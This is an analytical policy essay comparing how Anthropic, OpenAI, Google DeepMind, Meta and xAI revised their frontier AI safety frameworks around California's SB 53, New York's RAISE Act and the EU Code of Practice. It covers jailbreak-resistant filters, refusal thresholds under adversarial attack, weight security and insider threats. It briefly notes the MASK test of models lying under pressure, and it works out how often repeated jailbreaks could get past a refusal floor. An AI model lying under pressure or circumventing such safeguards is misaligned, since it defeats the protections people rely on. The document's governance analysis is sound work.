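Detail that disappears from a safeguard description may have moved elsewhere, most likely to a system card, a security page or a separate compliance document, such as the one Anthropic has published for SB 53 alongside its older policy. The Code also allows a Model Report to refer to information that the AI Office already has from other reports. Detail can also move within a document. METR's August summary named filtered training data, staged access and encrypted weights, while the November summary describes deployment safeguards only as "sufficient" and security safeguards only as "robust". Comparing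 the summaries alone would suggest that the framework had become vaguer, but the list of safeguards in the biology tier had barely changed.

Moving detail from a framework to a system card may still be a loss, because a system card covers only one model. If a company removes "the filters must stop 95 percent" from its framework and reports "the filters stopped 96 percent" in a system card, the public learns how the filters performed but no longer has the company's commitment to a minimum. In California and New York, companies must comply with the framework that the law requires, so a commitment that remains only in a voluntary policy may no longer bind the company in the same way.

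### Why the wording changed

When a company's clause becomes more precise after a law, the timing alone does not show that the law caused the change. The company's model may have become more capable, a rival may have published a better description, or the company may only then have built the safeguard it describes.

The developer's own explanation for changing its framework is the easiest evidence to find. Under both state laws, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the Code's changelog serves the same purpose. These explanations deserve scepticism, because a company would rather attribute a change to what it has learned than to a fine.

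Some wording almost certainly comes from a statute. METR's November version includes, among its tests for choosing which risks to assess, whether a model's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A footnote traces that list to SB 53. METR also provides a key showing which clauses come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither, but the key cannot always separate them. For example, the section on tiers comes from the Code, and a footnote adds that SB 53 covers the same subject.

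Most clauses are less distinctive, and company practice often shaped the law. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. New York's amending act, published by the New York State Senate, acknowledges in its findings that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. So when a company's framework matches a statute, the statute may have been modeled on the framework.

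Timing can rule out some causes of a framework change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers updated their frameworks in 2025, adding sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication. Both state laws took effect later, and neither lists manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to explain the manipulation sections. The Code does list manipulation, so it could explain an update made after July 2025, or an earlier one by a company that had followed the drafting.

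A more capable model is the better explanation if the biology clause became precise in the month that a model reached the biology tier, while the clauses on tiers that no model has reached stayed vague. A law should produce changes across the document and at several of the companies it covers. A rival's influence is most likely where a clause resembles an earlier one from another company and no regime requires it.

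The influence of competitors is hard to separate completely from that of the law. All three regimes refer to industry best practices, so one company's improvement can become part of what the law expects of the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored these frameworks, found that developers could improve by adopting their peers' best practices. It left open whether they would, which depended on competition and regulatory pressure.

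### Common errors

Several mistakes recur when people judge these texts, and most of them make a framework look better than it is.

- Counting length as precision. Ten pages on the history of biosecurity answer none of the five questions. Draft C is precise because of about five facts in it.
- Reading an example as a commitment. METR's imaginary developer requires identity checks for advanced biology functions, then adds that its interface "may" send unchecked users to a weaker model. Only the checks are a promise. "Such as" and "for example" need the same care.
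- Mistaking a past result for a standard. "The filters stopped 97 percent in May" does not oblige the company to stop 97 percent in June.
- Treating new vocabulary as new substance. Between METR's two versions, "safeguards" became "mitigations" and a "threshold" became a "tier" in places where nothing else changed.
- Comparing scores from different tests. A filter that stops 99 percent of blunt requests may be worse than one that stops 90 percent of requests from skilled attackers.
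- Confusing precision with strength. "We review flagged accounts once a year" is perfectly clear and nearly useless.
- Overlooking what has gone. Readers tend to notice new paragraphs, so it helps to start from the older version and ask where each of its promises went. ARI notes that a company under SB 53 can drop a commitment just by publishing an updated policy.
- Comparing a redacted text with a complete one. A developer that starts to mark its redactions may look more secretive than one that never wrote the detail down.

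## Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks before and after the laws

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two documents on severe risks. One is a voluntary safety policy that predates all three regimes, and the other is a compliance framework that the company wrote in response to them. A promise in an early version of the policy may have a counterpart in either current document or neither.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
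|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 | Preparedness Framework, version of April 2025 |
| Compliance framework | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Laws the company names | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | SB 53 and the Code, among "various frontier AI laws" |
| Risks in the compliance framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

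### Why each company keeps two documents

Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail such plans. In its announcement, Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

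Part of the reason is that the definitions differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Under SB 53, an incident with 51 deaths is enough. A company that used both meanings in one document would have to specify in every clause which one applied. Anthropic also wants to keep the policy short and focused, so it handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents.

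OpenAI published its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains, much as Anthropic does, that the voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on a legal threshold for training compute.

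These reasons are sensible, but the split also has a legal effect that neither company mentions. A promise made only in a voluntary policy probably does not bind the company under the state laws. OpenAI separates its two documents less cleanly than Anthropic does. OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how it decides on releases. An enforcer could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the statutory framework.

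### Which laws the compliance frameworks cover

Anthropic's December 2025 announcement described a framework covering the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the description on Anthropic's transparency hub also included harmful manipulation. Of the three regimes, only the Code covers manipulation, so Anthropic probably now uses the framework to comply with the Code as well. Neither description mentions the Code by name, although Anthropic has signed it.

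OpenAI states explicitly that its Frontier Governance Framework is the framework SB 53 requires. Under the Code, the same document is only the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, which goes to the AI Office. A Californian official who found the public document lacking in detail therefore could not cite the fuller European version as the framework that OpenAI must follow.

OpenAI's framework does not mention New York's RAISE Act, but some of its wording comes directly from the EU Code of Practice and SB 53. Its definition of loss of control includes SB 53's list of crimes, from murder to theft. Its rules on when OpenAI will update a model's report cite the Code by appendix number.

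OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in the document because the Code covers it, but calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no tiers. It describes three tiers for each of the other three risks. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four, so OpenAI still needs to add them for manipulation unless its unpublished framework already contains them.

### Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons

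Anthropic says that much of its compliance framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Its public descriptions of the framework list contents such as a tiered system for evaluating models and an account of how the company protects weights, but they don't name any individual safeguard. The scores for Anthropic below compare two versions of its voluntary policy and exclude the compliance framework.

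The older text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025. It required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had this capability, it had to treat the model as though it did.

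The ASL-3 standard for deployment consisted of seven criteria that Anthropic had to show it met. For example, it had to build several layers of defence, fix newly discovered jailbreaks quickly, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was still within the accepted level of risk. The criteria mostly described what the safeguards had to achieve, with very little detail about the safeguards themselves.

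In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The framework also lists red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters.

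| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Partly: "a series of defensive layers", with refusals as an example | Yes: filters, trusted access, bug bounties |
| Trigger | Yes: a model that helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Yes: nearly the same words |
| Standard | Yes: attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" must be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help | Yes, but relative: as robust as "our initial Constitutional Classifiers" |
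| Evidence | Partly: red-teaming, with no set hours or pass mark | Partly: a published Risk Report every three to six months |
| Exceptions | Yes: two named officers may approve interim measures that give equal assurance | Partly: Anthropic may deviate if it reports noteworthy changes |

The measure became more precise, but the standard changed in kind and is harder to judge. The company can easily compare a filter with an earlier one by running the same attacks against both. However, the benchmark dates from 2025, and the models behind the filter keep improving. If a newer filter stops the same share of attacks and the few answers that get through are much more useful to a would-be attacker, the risk has gone up even though the company has kept its promise. Version 2.2 avoided this problem by describing the attacker and the harm.

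Version 3.4 still contains a standard of the older kind, in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. It says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says it cannot guarantee that it will.

A footnote further weakens the more precise text by describing the column containing Anthropic's own plans as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. The nearest commitment elsewhere in the policy concerns Risk Reports, which are public assessments of the risks from Anthropic's models. The company will keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". So Anthropic can change a filter it has described in a Risk Report, but it must report any noteworthy change, usually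 in a later Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

The biggest loss is the rule for what happens when safeguards are not ready. Under Version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 protections or adequate interim measures in place, it would replace the released model with a less capable one, and for a security failure it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of comparable or more capable models. Version 3.4 has no such rule for the biology tier. Its commitment to delay development applies to models that can largely automate AI research, and it depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as it could before.

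### The higher biology tier

The change is clearer at the next tier up. Version 2.2 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic expected these models to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined.

Anthropic revised this tier in May 2026 to track the threat better. Version 3.4 describes the danger much more precisely. The tier now covers a model that lets a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "well-resourced" means, for example, having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, "a small number" means something like hundreds, and the harm would be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

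The trigger taken alone is an improvement, but the planned safeguards did not become stronger to match. Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", applied to a wider range of uses, and policy recommendations for detecting such threats early. The more demanding safeguards appear in its recommendations for the industry, including security at roughly RAND's fourth level, which is meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers. In 2025 the company had expected this tier to require a new level of protection, but in 2026 it planned to extend the existing one.

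Version 3.4 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its tiers, leaving chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's compliance framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow, still covers all four. On this one topic, the split between the two documents may have left the public with a firmer commitment than before.

### Anthropic's protection of model weights

Version 2.2 set an unusually clear standard for security. Anthropic listed the attackers its safeguards should withstand, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It also listed attackers it did not plan for, above all state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

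Version 3.4 replaces this with one phrase in its plan for the same tier, "a number of noteworthy security controls".

| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Partly: categories such as encryption, software inventories and "intruder deception techniques" | No |
| Trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Standard | Yes: named attackers in and out of scope | Partly: as robust as the existing ASL-3 protections |
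| Evidence | Yes: independent validation, sampling audits and expert red-teamers | Partly: Risk Reports must discuss effectiveness |
| Exceptions | Yes: interim measures of equal assurance | Partly: deviations that Anthropic reports |

Some of this detail is still available in older documents. Version 3.4 links to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of its ASL-3 protections, but readers have to reconstruct the security standard themselves. The announcement is also 14 months old, and it is unclear which parts of the old list of attackers still apply.

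The clearest text on how Anthropic protects its weights is a list of 17 planned security controls for ASL-3, published in October 2024, before either version. To reach the weights, an employee would need a hardware authentication device, a justification and approval, and would get only temporary access. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders. On the five questions, this list describes the measure much better than any later version of the policy, but Anthropic called the descriptions "non-binding".

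That list weakens one possible defence of the 2026 wording, that details about security help thieves. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the redactions in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of its safety goals. But the reason hardly applies to a sentence such as "two people must approve access to the weights", because the company had already published more than that.

Anthropic (2026), a policy proposal from June, says developers should describe their security programme "at a general level" in public and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. The Code similarly separates what developers tell the public from what they give the AI Office, but SB 53 does not. The proposal would also treat any theft of weights as a reportable incident, which the state laws do not.

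### A footnote on insiders

Version 2.2 also made the security clause clearer but weaker. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the ASL-3 security standard before May 2025 were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders in general, whom a footnote defines as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

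The standard did not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights, such as an engineer who worked on the relevant systems every day, though it did cover a sales manager with no access to them. Anthropic said it would still apply robust controls against basic insider risk and was working on stronger protections for higher security levels.

The Code came out two months later. A Security Goal that kept the exclusion in Anthropic's 2025 footnote would probably fall short of the Code's requirements on insiders, so what Anthropic tells the AI Office about insiders has to go further than Version 2.2 did.

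### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Most of these changes came with Version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked over more than two years and to increase transparency and accountability. In the policy itself, Anthropic mainly argues that developers face a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

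Anthropic also explains that, at this stage, it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which safeguards future models will need.

The collective action argument can justify dropping the promise to pause. It is a weaker justification for describing weight security more vaguely, since a company does not fall behind its rivals by listing the attackers it defends against. The argument about advance detail is stronger, and the new biology clause is consistent with it, since Anthropic became more specific about a filter it already runs and less specific about what it will do at higher tiers. But Anthropic also became less specific about ASL-3 security, which already existed.

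GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers the Risk Reports and the Roadmap valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow. In its view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react.

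The policy partly addresses the objection about self-reporting. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the report's redactions would prevent a reader from judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review. Neither rule guarantees that an outsider will check the biology filters on an ordinary release.

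When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company may have abandoned an early promise about its ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete later added a further response from Anthropic and clarified that the company's version history did not explicitly highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked from that page discussed it. Readers comparing versions may therefore need the marked-up copy as well as the company's summary.

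In December 2025, Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies. Two months later, it rewrote its voluntary policy, partly because of competition. It did so openly and gave its reasons, so the rewrite did not contradict that statement. But the law did not cover the pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary policy rather than the compliance framework.

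None of the three regimes easily explains why Anthropic's voluntary policy became looser, since they all push towards more disclosure. They may have made the rewrite easier, because a company with a separate document for regulators no longer needs its voluntary policy to satisfy them, though Anthropic does not give this as a reason.

### OpenAI's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons

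OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires that, before release, a model at its High tier have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. An appendix gives examples, such as refusals that resist jailbreaks, monitoring of use, and access limited to trusted users, and suggests ways to test each one. Of the five questions, the framework clearly answers the one about the trigger and partly answers those about the measure and the evidence. The standard is weak because "sufficiently" isn't tied to a specific attacker or number. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

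The 2026 compliance framework keeps the High tier for biology but renames it Tier 2, and it adds examples to each tier. The Tier 2 examples include troubleshooting help that is accurate enough to work and hard for a non-specialist to find on the open internet.

Little description of the safeguards themselves remains. In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI writes that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them to a model's capability and deployment. The section does not mention refusals, filters on what users send, or trusted access. It mentions classifiers and human review only as ways to find out after release whether further measures are needed.

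| Question | Biological and chemical misuse | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Partly: "classifiers, automated detection, human review, and investigations" after release | Yes: encryption, "multi-party approval", detailed logs |
| Trigger | Partly: if risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" | Partly: all "unreleased" weights, with no stronger step at higher tiers |
| Standard | No: "appropriate" | No: no attacker named |
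| Evidence | Partly: a documented justification; outside tests "may" take place | Partly: audits and red-teaming, with no schedule or pass mark |
| Exceptions | No | No |

OpenAI's compliance framework is less precise about misuse than its voluntary policy. The framework's one firm rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures that sufficiently minimise the risk. But the company decides what is acceptable, and the framework does not link any tier to any safeguard.

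OpenAI's wording closely follows Measure 5.1 of the Code, with the same adjective and qualification about how the company releases the model, but it omits the Code's requirement that safeguards be robust under attack. Elsewhere OpenAI says that it assesses how effective its safeguards are and that outside experts may stress-test them, but it doesn't say how well the safeguards must perform.

The three regimes would probably treat this differently. It may be enough as a public summary under the Code, since the AI Office can read the full version. It also resembles Draft A from the previous section, which arguably passes in California. New York's "in detail" requirement will be harder to satisfy. OpenAI could fix most of the problem by moving two or three examples from the Preparedness Framework into the new document and stating them as commitments.

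Both documents leave the results to system cards, which do not commit OpenAI to anything on its next model.

OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards in this area mainly address biological and chemical threats. It explains that much of the information needed for a nuclear weapon is classified and that materials are hard to obtain. It promises further research on radiological and nuclear risks but no specific safeguard, which leaves this part of the framework thin even though both SB 53 and the Code cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

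### OpenAI's protection of model weights

The security section is the most specific part of the compliance framework. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires multi-factor authentication and more than one person's approval for access, and keeps detailed logs. It limits how fast anyone can extract data through the interfaces to the weights. It screens and trains employees and contractors, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. To check these protections, it lists red-teaming, penetration tests and outside audits against established security standards.

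OpenAI's list of safeguards doesn't name any attackers. Readers learn that two people must approve access, but not whether the safeguards together are meant to stop a criminal gang, a bribed administrator or an intelligence service. By contrast, Anthropic's Version 2.2 listed the attackers clearly but described its safeguards mostly in broad categories. OpenAI's full framework or its Model Reports should name the attackers in a Security Goal, as the Code requires.

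OpenAI also words some safeguards less firmly than others. It says access to the weights "is" rate limited, but that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access through interfaces. The company calls the list "non-exhaustive", which is a fair caution against reading it as complete but does not weaken the items on it.

The Preparedness Framework already called for security controls at the High tier. The compliance framework applies its list of security controls to unreleased weights in general, which widens the coverage but no longer ties stronger protection to more dangerous models. The phrase "unreleased model weights" also appears in SB 53, and the four headings in OpenAI's list (the weights, the interfaces to them, insiders, and assurance) match four of the five parts of the Code's security appendix.

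OpenAI's text is most specific on security, where the Code is also most specific, and vaguest on misuse, where the Code's examples are optional. OpenAI also had security certificates to cite, so the Code is not the only reason for this pattern. But the headings match too closely for it to be an accident, which suggests that regulators who want developers to name safeguards in public frameworks should first give examples of those safeguards.

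## Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's frameworks before and after the laws

Comparing Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can help show whether signing the Code affects what a company publishes, because they made different choices. Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta had signed none of it by the end of July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the whole Code, so comparing them cannot show this. SB 53 almost certainly covers Google, Meta and xAI.

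Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate compliance documents, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to. Google DeepMind's website lists four versions of one framework and nothing written specifically for either law. Version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), was the last before SB 53 took effect. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), replaced it on 17 April 2026.

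Meta replaced its framework in the same month. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, holds a copy of the older text, *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), and dates it to February 2025. Meta called the replacement, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

xAI has rewritten its framework twice. It published xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in August 2025. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, it issued xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which opens with a statement that it complies with the Californian law. Six months later came xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, about a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Its footnotes cite the Code, and it does not name SB 53.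 The scores below use the August text as the earlier one, because xAI had already written the December text for SB 53.

Each company has a single document, so the promises in it are probably binding under SB 53. That gives all three a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

### Safeguards against misuse

The scores in this table cover biological and chemical weapons. Each cell gives the earlier text's score first and the current text's second.

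| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Partly, partly | Partly, partly | Yes, partly |
| Trigger | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| Standard | No, partly | No, yes (as an example) | Yes, no |
| Evidence | Partly, partly | Partly, yes | Partly, partly |
| Exceptions | Partly, partly | No, partly | Partly, partly |

In 2025 Google DeepMind listed six safeguards that it "may" apply to a model at one of its tiers: safety training, monitoring, account moderation, finding and fixing jailbreaks, checking users' identities, and bug bounties. It repeated the list word for word in 2026.

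The trigger changed more. Google DeepMind added a lower tier for models that could help attackers with low to medium resources cause "significant but not severe harm" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not quantify "significant" or "severe", so an outsider cannot tell where the lower tier ends and the higher one begins.

In 2025 the company said it would accept a model's remaining risk "if, for example," it judged its safeguards sufficient. In 2026 it deleted "for example", which turned the examples into requirements. It also deleted "reliably" from its claim that the process would "reliably prevent" the release of models with unacceptable risk, which weakened the claim.

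Both versions of Google's framework require safeguards to reduce risk to an "acceptable level", and Google decides what level is acceptable. The 2025 version's example of good evidence was tests implying that the risk was substantially lower than it would be without safeguards, but even a mediocre filter might achieve that. The 2026 version gives a better example, tests suggesting that attackers are "unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards".

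Google may also count it in a model's favour that a rival's public model is equally dangerous and less well protected. This is a fair way to estimate how much risk a release adds, but it makes the standard depend partly on the least careful competitor. Google does not promise to tell the public when it relies on this comparison. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

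Meta's framework gained the most precision. In the older text, Meta mainly promised to reduce risk to a "moderate" level before release and gave examples of safeguards such as fine-tuning and misuse filters. It now sets minimum scores on BioTIER, a test of how often a model refuses requests for information that could help develop biological weapons. Before release, at least 80 percent of the model's responses must be refusals or otherwise safe. The minimum is 40 percent against "all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio".

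The second figure has two possible meanings. On the stricter reading, the model must refuse the same 40 percent of dangerous requests whichever jailbreak in the portfolio is used. On the looser reading, it must refuse 40 percent under each jailbreak, but the refused requests can differ from one jailbreak to the next. Under the looser reading, a user who tried three jailbreaks on one request would succeed at least once about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³), if the attempts were independent. Meta promises that its report on each model will list the attacks it used, which should help readers tell which reading is right.

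Both readings allow a failure rate of up to 60 percent under attack, which is high for a safeguard against biological weapons. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more dangerous models. Elsewhere it requires evidence of "reliable refusal", and the figures show how much failure that phrase could allow.

Meta also describes the attacker better than before. For a model available only through Meta's own services, it assumes competent, motivated attackers who use the best available jailbreaks. For a model with downloadable weights, it also assumes attackers who can train the model further. The Code, which Meta has not signed, also gives jailbreaks and further training as examples of adversarial pressure.

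Meta provisionally rates a model "high" risk for cyberattacks, and holds back its deployment until harder tests are complete, if the model solves at least 75 percent of simple hacking exercises in any category with ten attempts at each. Allowing ten attempts makes this threshold quite easy to reach. If all the exercises were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 13 percent of single attempts would reach it, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75.

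Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the first under the new framework, concluded that the remaining risk from releasing the Muse Spark model in the Meta AI assistant was acceptable in all three of the framework's areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

xAI went the other way. In August 2025 xAI described filters that watched conversations for specific steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting round supply controls or obtaining pathogens on official lists. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a test that xAI had built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. xAI kept the figure and the steps in December. By June 2026 xAI had removed both.

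The June text still includes refusal training, instructions in the system prompt and filters, but xAI now applies them "as appropriate". In 2025, a prompt triggered stronger safeguards if it posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of contributing to such weapons. In 2026, it had to "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread them. The new trigger is just as clear but probably narrower, because careful attackers hide their intent. The filters may still catch some of these attackers' requests, since xAI applies them by topic.

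According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI did not say whether it had met the old 1-in-20 limit, and meeting it would be little evidence of safety. The August text did not specify whether the restricted questions included jailbreaks, and outsiders could not run xAI's internal test. A second, weaker threshold, also gone by June, allowed a model to be dishonest in just under half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

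Deleting the 1 in 20 limit makes xAI's framework harder to check, even though the limit was weak. Critics could call it too lenient or ask xAI for the result, but they can't do either with the phrase "appropriate safety mitigations". The list of restricted steps was probably the greater loss, because it showed which kinds of help the filters were supposed to block. xAI gives no reasons for these deletions in the June text, but it may have separately published the justification that SB 53 requires.

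xAI's changes to its cyberattack safeguards look more like a response to better models than to a law. In 2025 xAI relied on basic refusals, because outside tests had found its models less skilled at hacking than a human professional. In June 2026 it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it described refusal training, moderation filters and monitoring of live use.

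### Protection of model weights

For Meta's current text, these scores rest on its table of risk tiers and its main passage on weight security.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Partly, partly | Partly, no | No, yes |
| Trigger | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Partly, partly |
| Standard | Yes, yes | No, no | Partly, yes |
| Evidence | Partly, partly | No, partly | No, partly |
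| Exceptions | Partly, partly | Partly, partly | No, no |

In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's second security level for models at its weapons, cyberattack and manipulation tiers. In 2026, it raised this to its own "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's examples include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response.

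The Code is a likely cause of this change. In its version history, Google says it raised the level "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats", the two groups that the Code's Security Goals must cover. Google also kept its original argument against stricter security, which is that the people whom a weapons-capable model would help most are unlikely to pose a theft threat on the scale that RAND's third level addresses. That argument supports level 2 but not the "+". SB 53 may also have influenced Google, which now covers unauthorised "modification" of weights, a term in the Californian clause.

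Google may still fall short of the Code's minimum, which Campos reads as roughly RAND's third level. Google reserves level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research. It describes that level as level 2+ with further measures, including some "designed to prevent unilateral access". Google lists this protection only at level 3, although an employee who can access the weights without anyone else's approval is an obvious insider threat. The lists are only examples, and Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, so it may already require a second person's approval.

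Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but says stricter security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Because Google states this trade-off, readers can dispute it. The trade-off would be harder to defend under the Code, which requires a company's Security Goal to cover any attacker the company expects.

Both versions of Google's framework also allow broad exceptions. Google can depart from the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

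Meta's newer framework is vaguer about how it protects model weights. The older one allowed access only to a core research team at the "high" tier and to a small number of experts at the "critical" tier. The newer one promises "protocols for heightened access controls" at both tiers, and a "baseline of controls" against theft or tampering by "internal and external threat actors". Neither passage names a specific control or describes how capable those actors are. At the critical tier, Meta still limits protection to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

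The new wording covers the insiders, outsiders and tampering that SB 53 mentions, so it probably satisfies California's clause if the framework also describes Meta's actual practices. Meta promises to summarize its approach to weight security in its report on each model, but this could differ from one model to the next.

Meta has released many models with downloadable weights, to a greater extent than Google DeepMind or xAI. Nobody needs to steal weights they can download, which may explain why Meta never developed a detailed security clause. That explanation is weaker for a model such as Muse Spark, which the report assesses as part of Meta's own assistant.

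xAI improved most on weights, in two steps. In August 2025 xAI said only that its security was enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. In December xAI added three practices: encrypting the weights, limiting access by job role, and monitoring in real time "to prevent unauthorized transfer". The last phrase closely follows SB 53's clause on weights.

In June 2026 xAI kept those practices and promised to maintain a documented Security Goal, a term taken from the Code. The goal covers sophisticated non-state attackers, insiders, state-sponsored attackers and "other foreseeable actors", and xAI will review it at least once a year. The company now bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors and other outside organisations. It supports this with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which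 outside auditors check whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

xAI's security commitment became weaker as it covered more kinds of attackers. In 2025 xAI said its security was "sufficient to prevent" theft by one kind of attacker. In 2026 it says its safeguards are "designed to protect against" several kinds, including states, but it does not say how well they would work. SOC 2 auditors check a company's controls, a much less demanding test than having experts try to steal the weights.

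### Signing the Code and precision on security

Two of these three companies signed the Code's safety chapter, and both describe the attackers they defend against. The third did not sign and has the least precise clause on model weights. This fits the rules, since only the Code includes a commitment to name those attackers.

xAI's two rewrites support the same reading. The December text, written for SB 53, gained practices, and the June text, written with the Code in mind, gained a list of attackers and a form of outside evidence. Comparing xAI with itself removes many differences between companies, such as size and attitude to open weights. But it does not isolate the laws completely, because xAI had already signed the chapter before it wrote the December text, and by June it had six more months in which to build its defences.

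The pattern reverses for misuse. Meta, which did not sign the Code, is now the only one of the three to publish a refusal rate that a model must reach. xAI deleted its figure when it adopted the Code's vocabulary. This may be because signatories can give their numbers to the AI Office privately and publish only a summary, while Meta has no such arrangement and must persuade outsiders with its public text. If so, the Code could make the published frameworks less informative while giving regulators better information.

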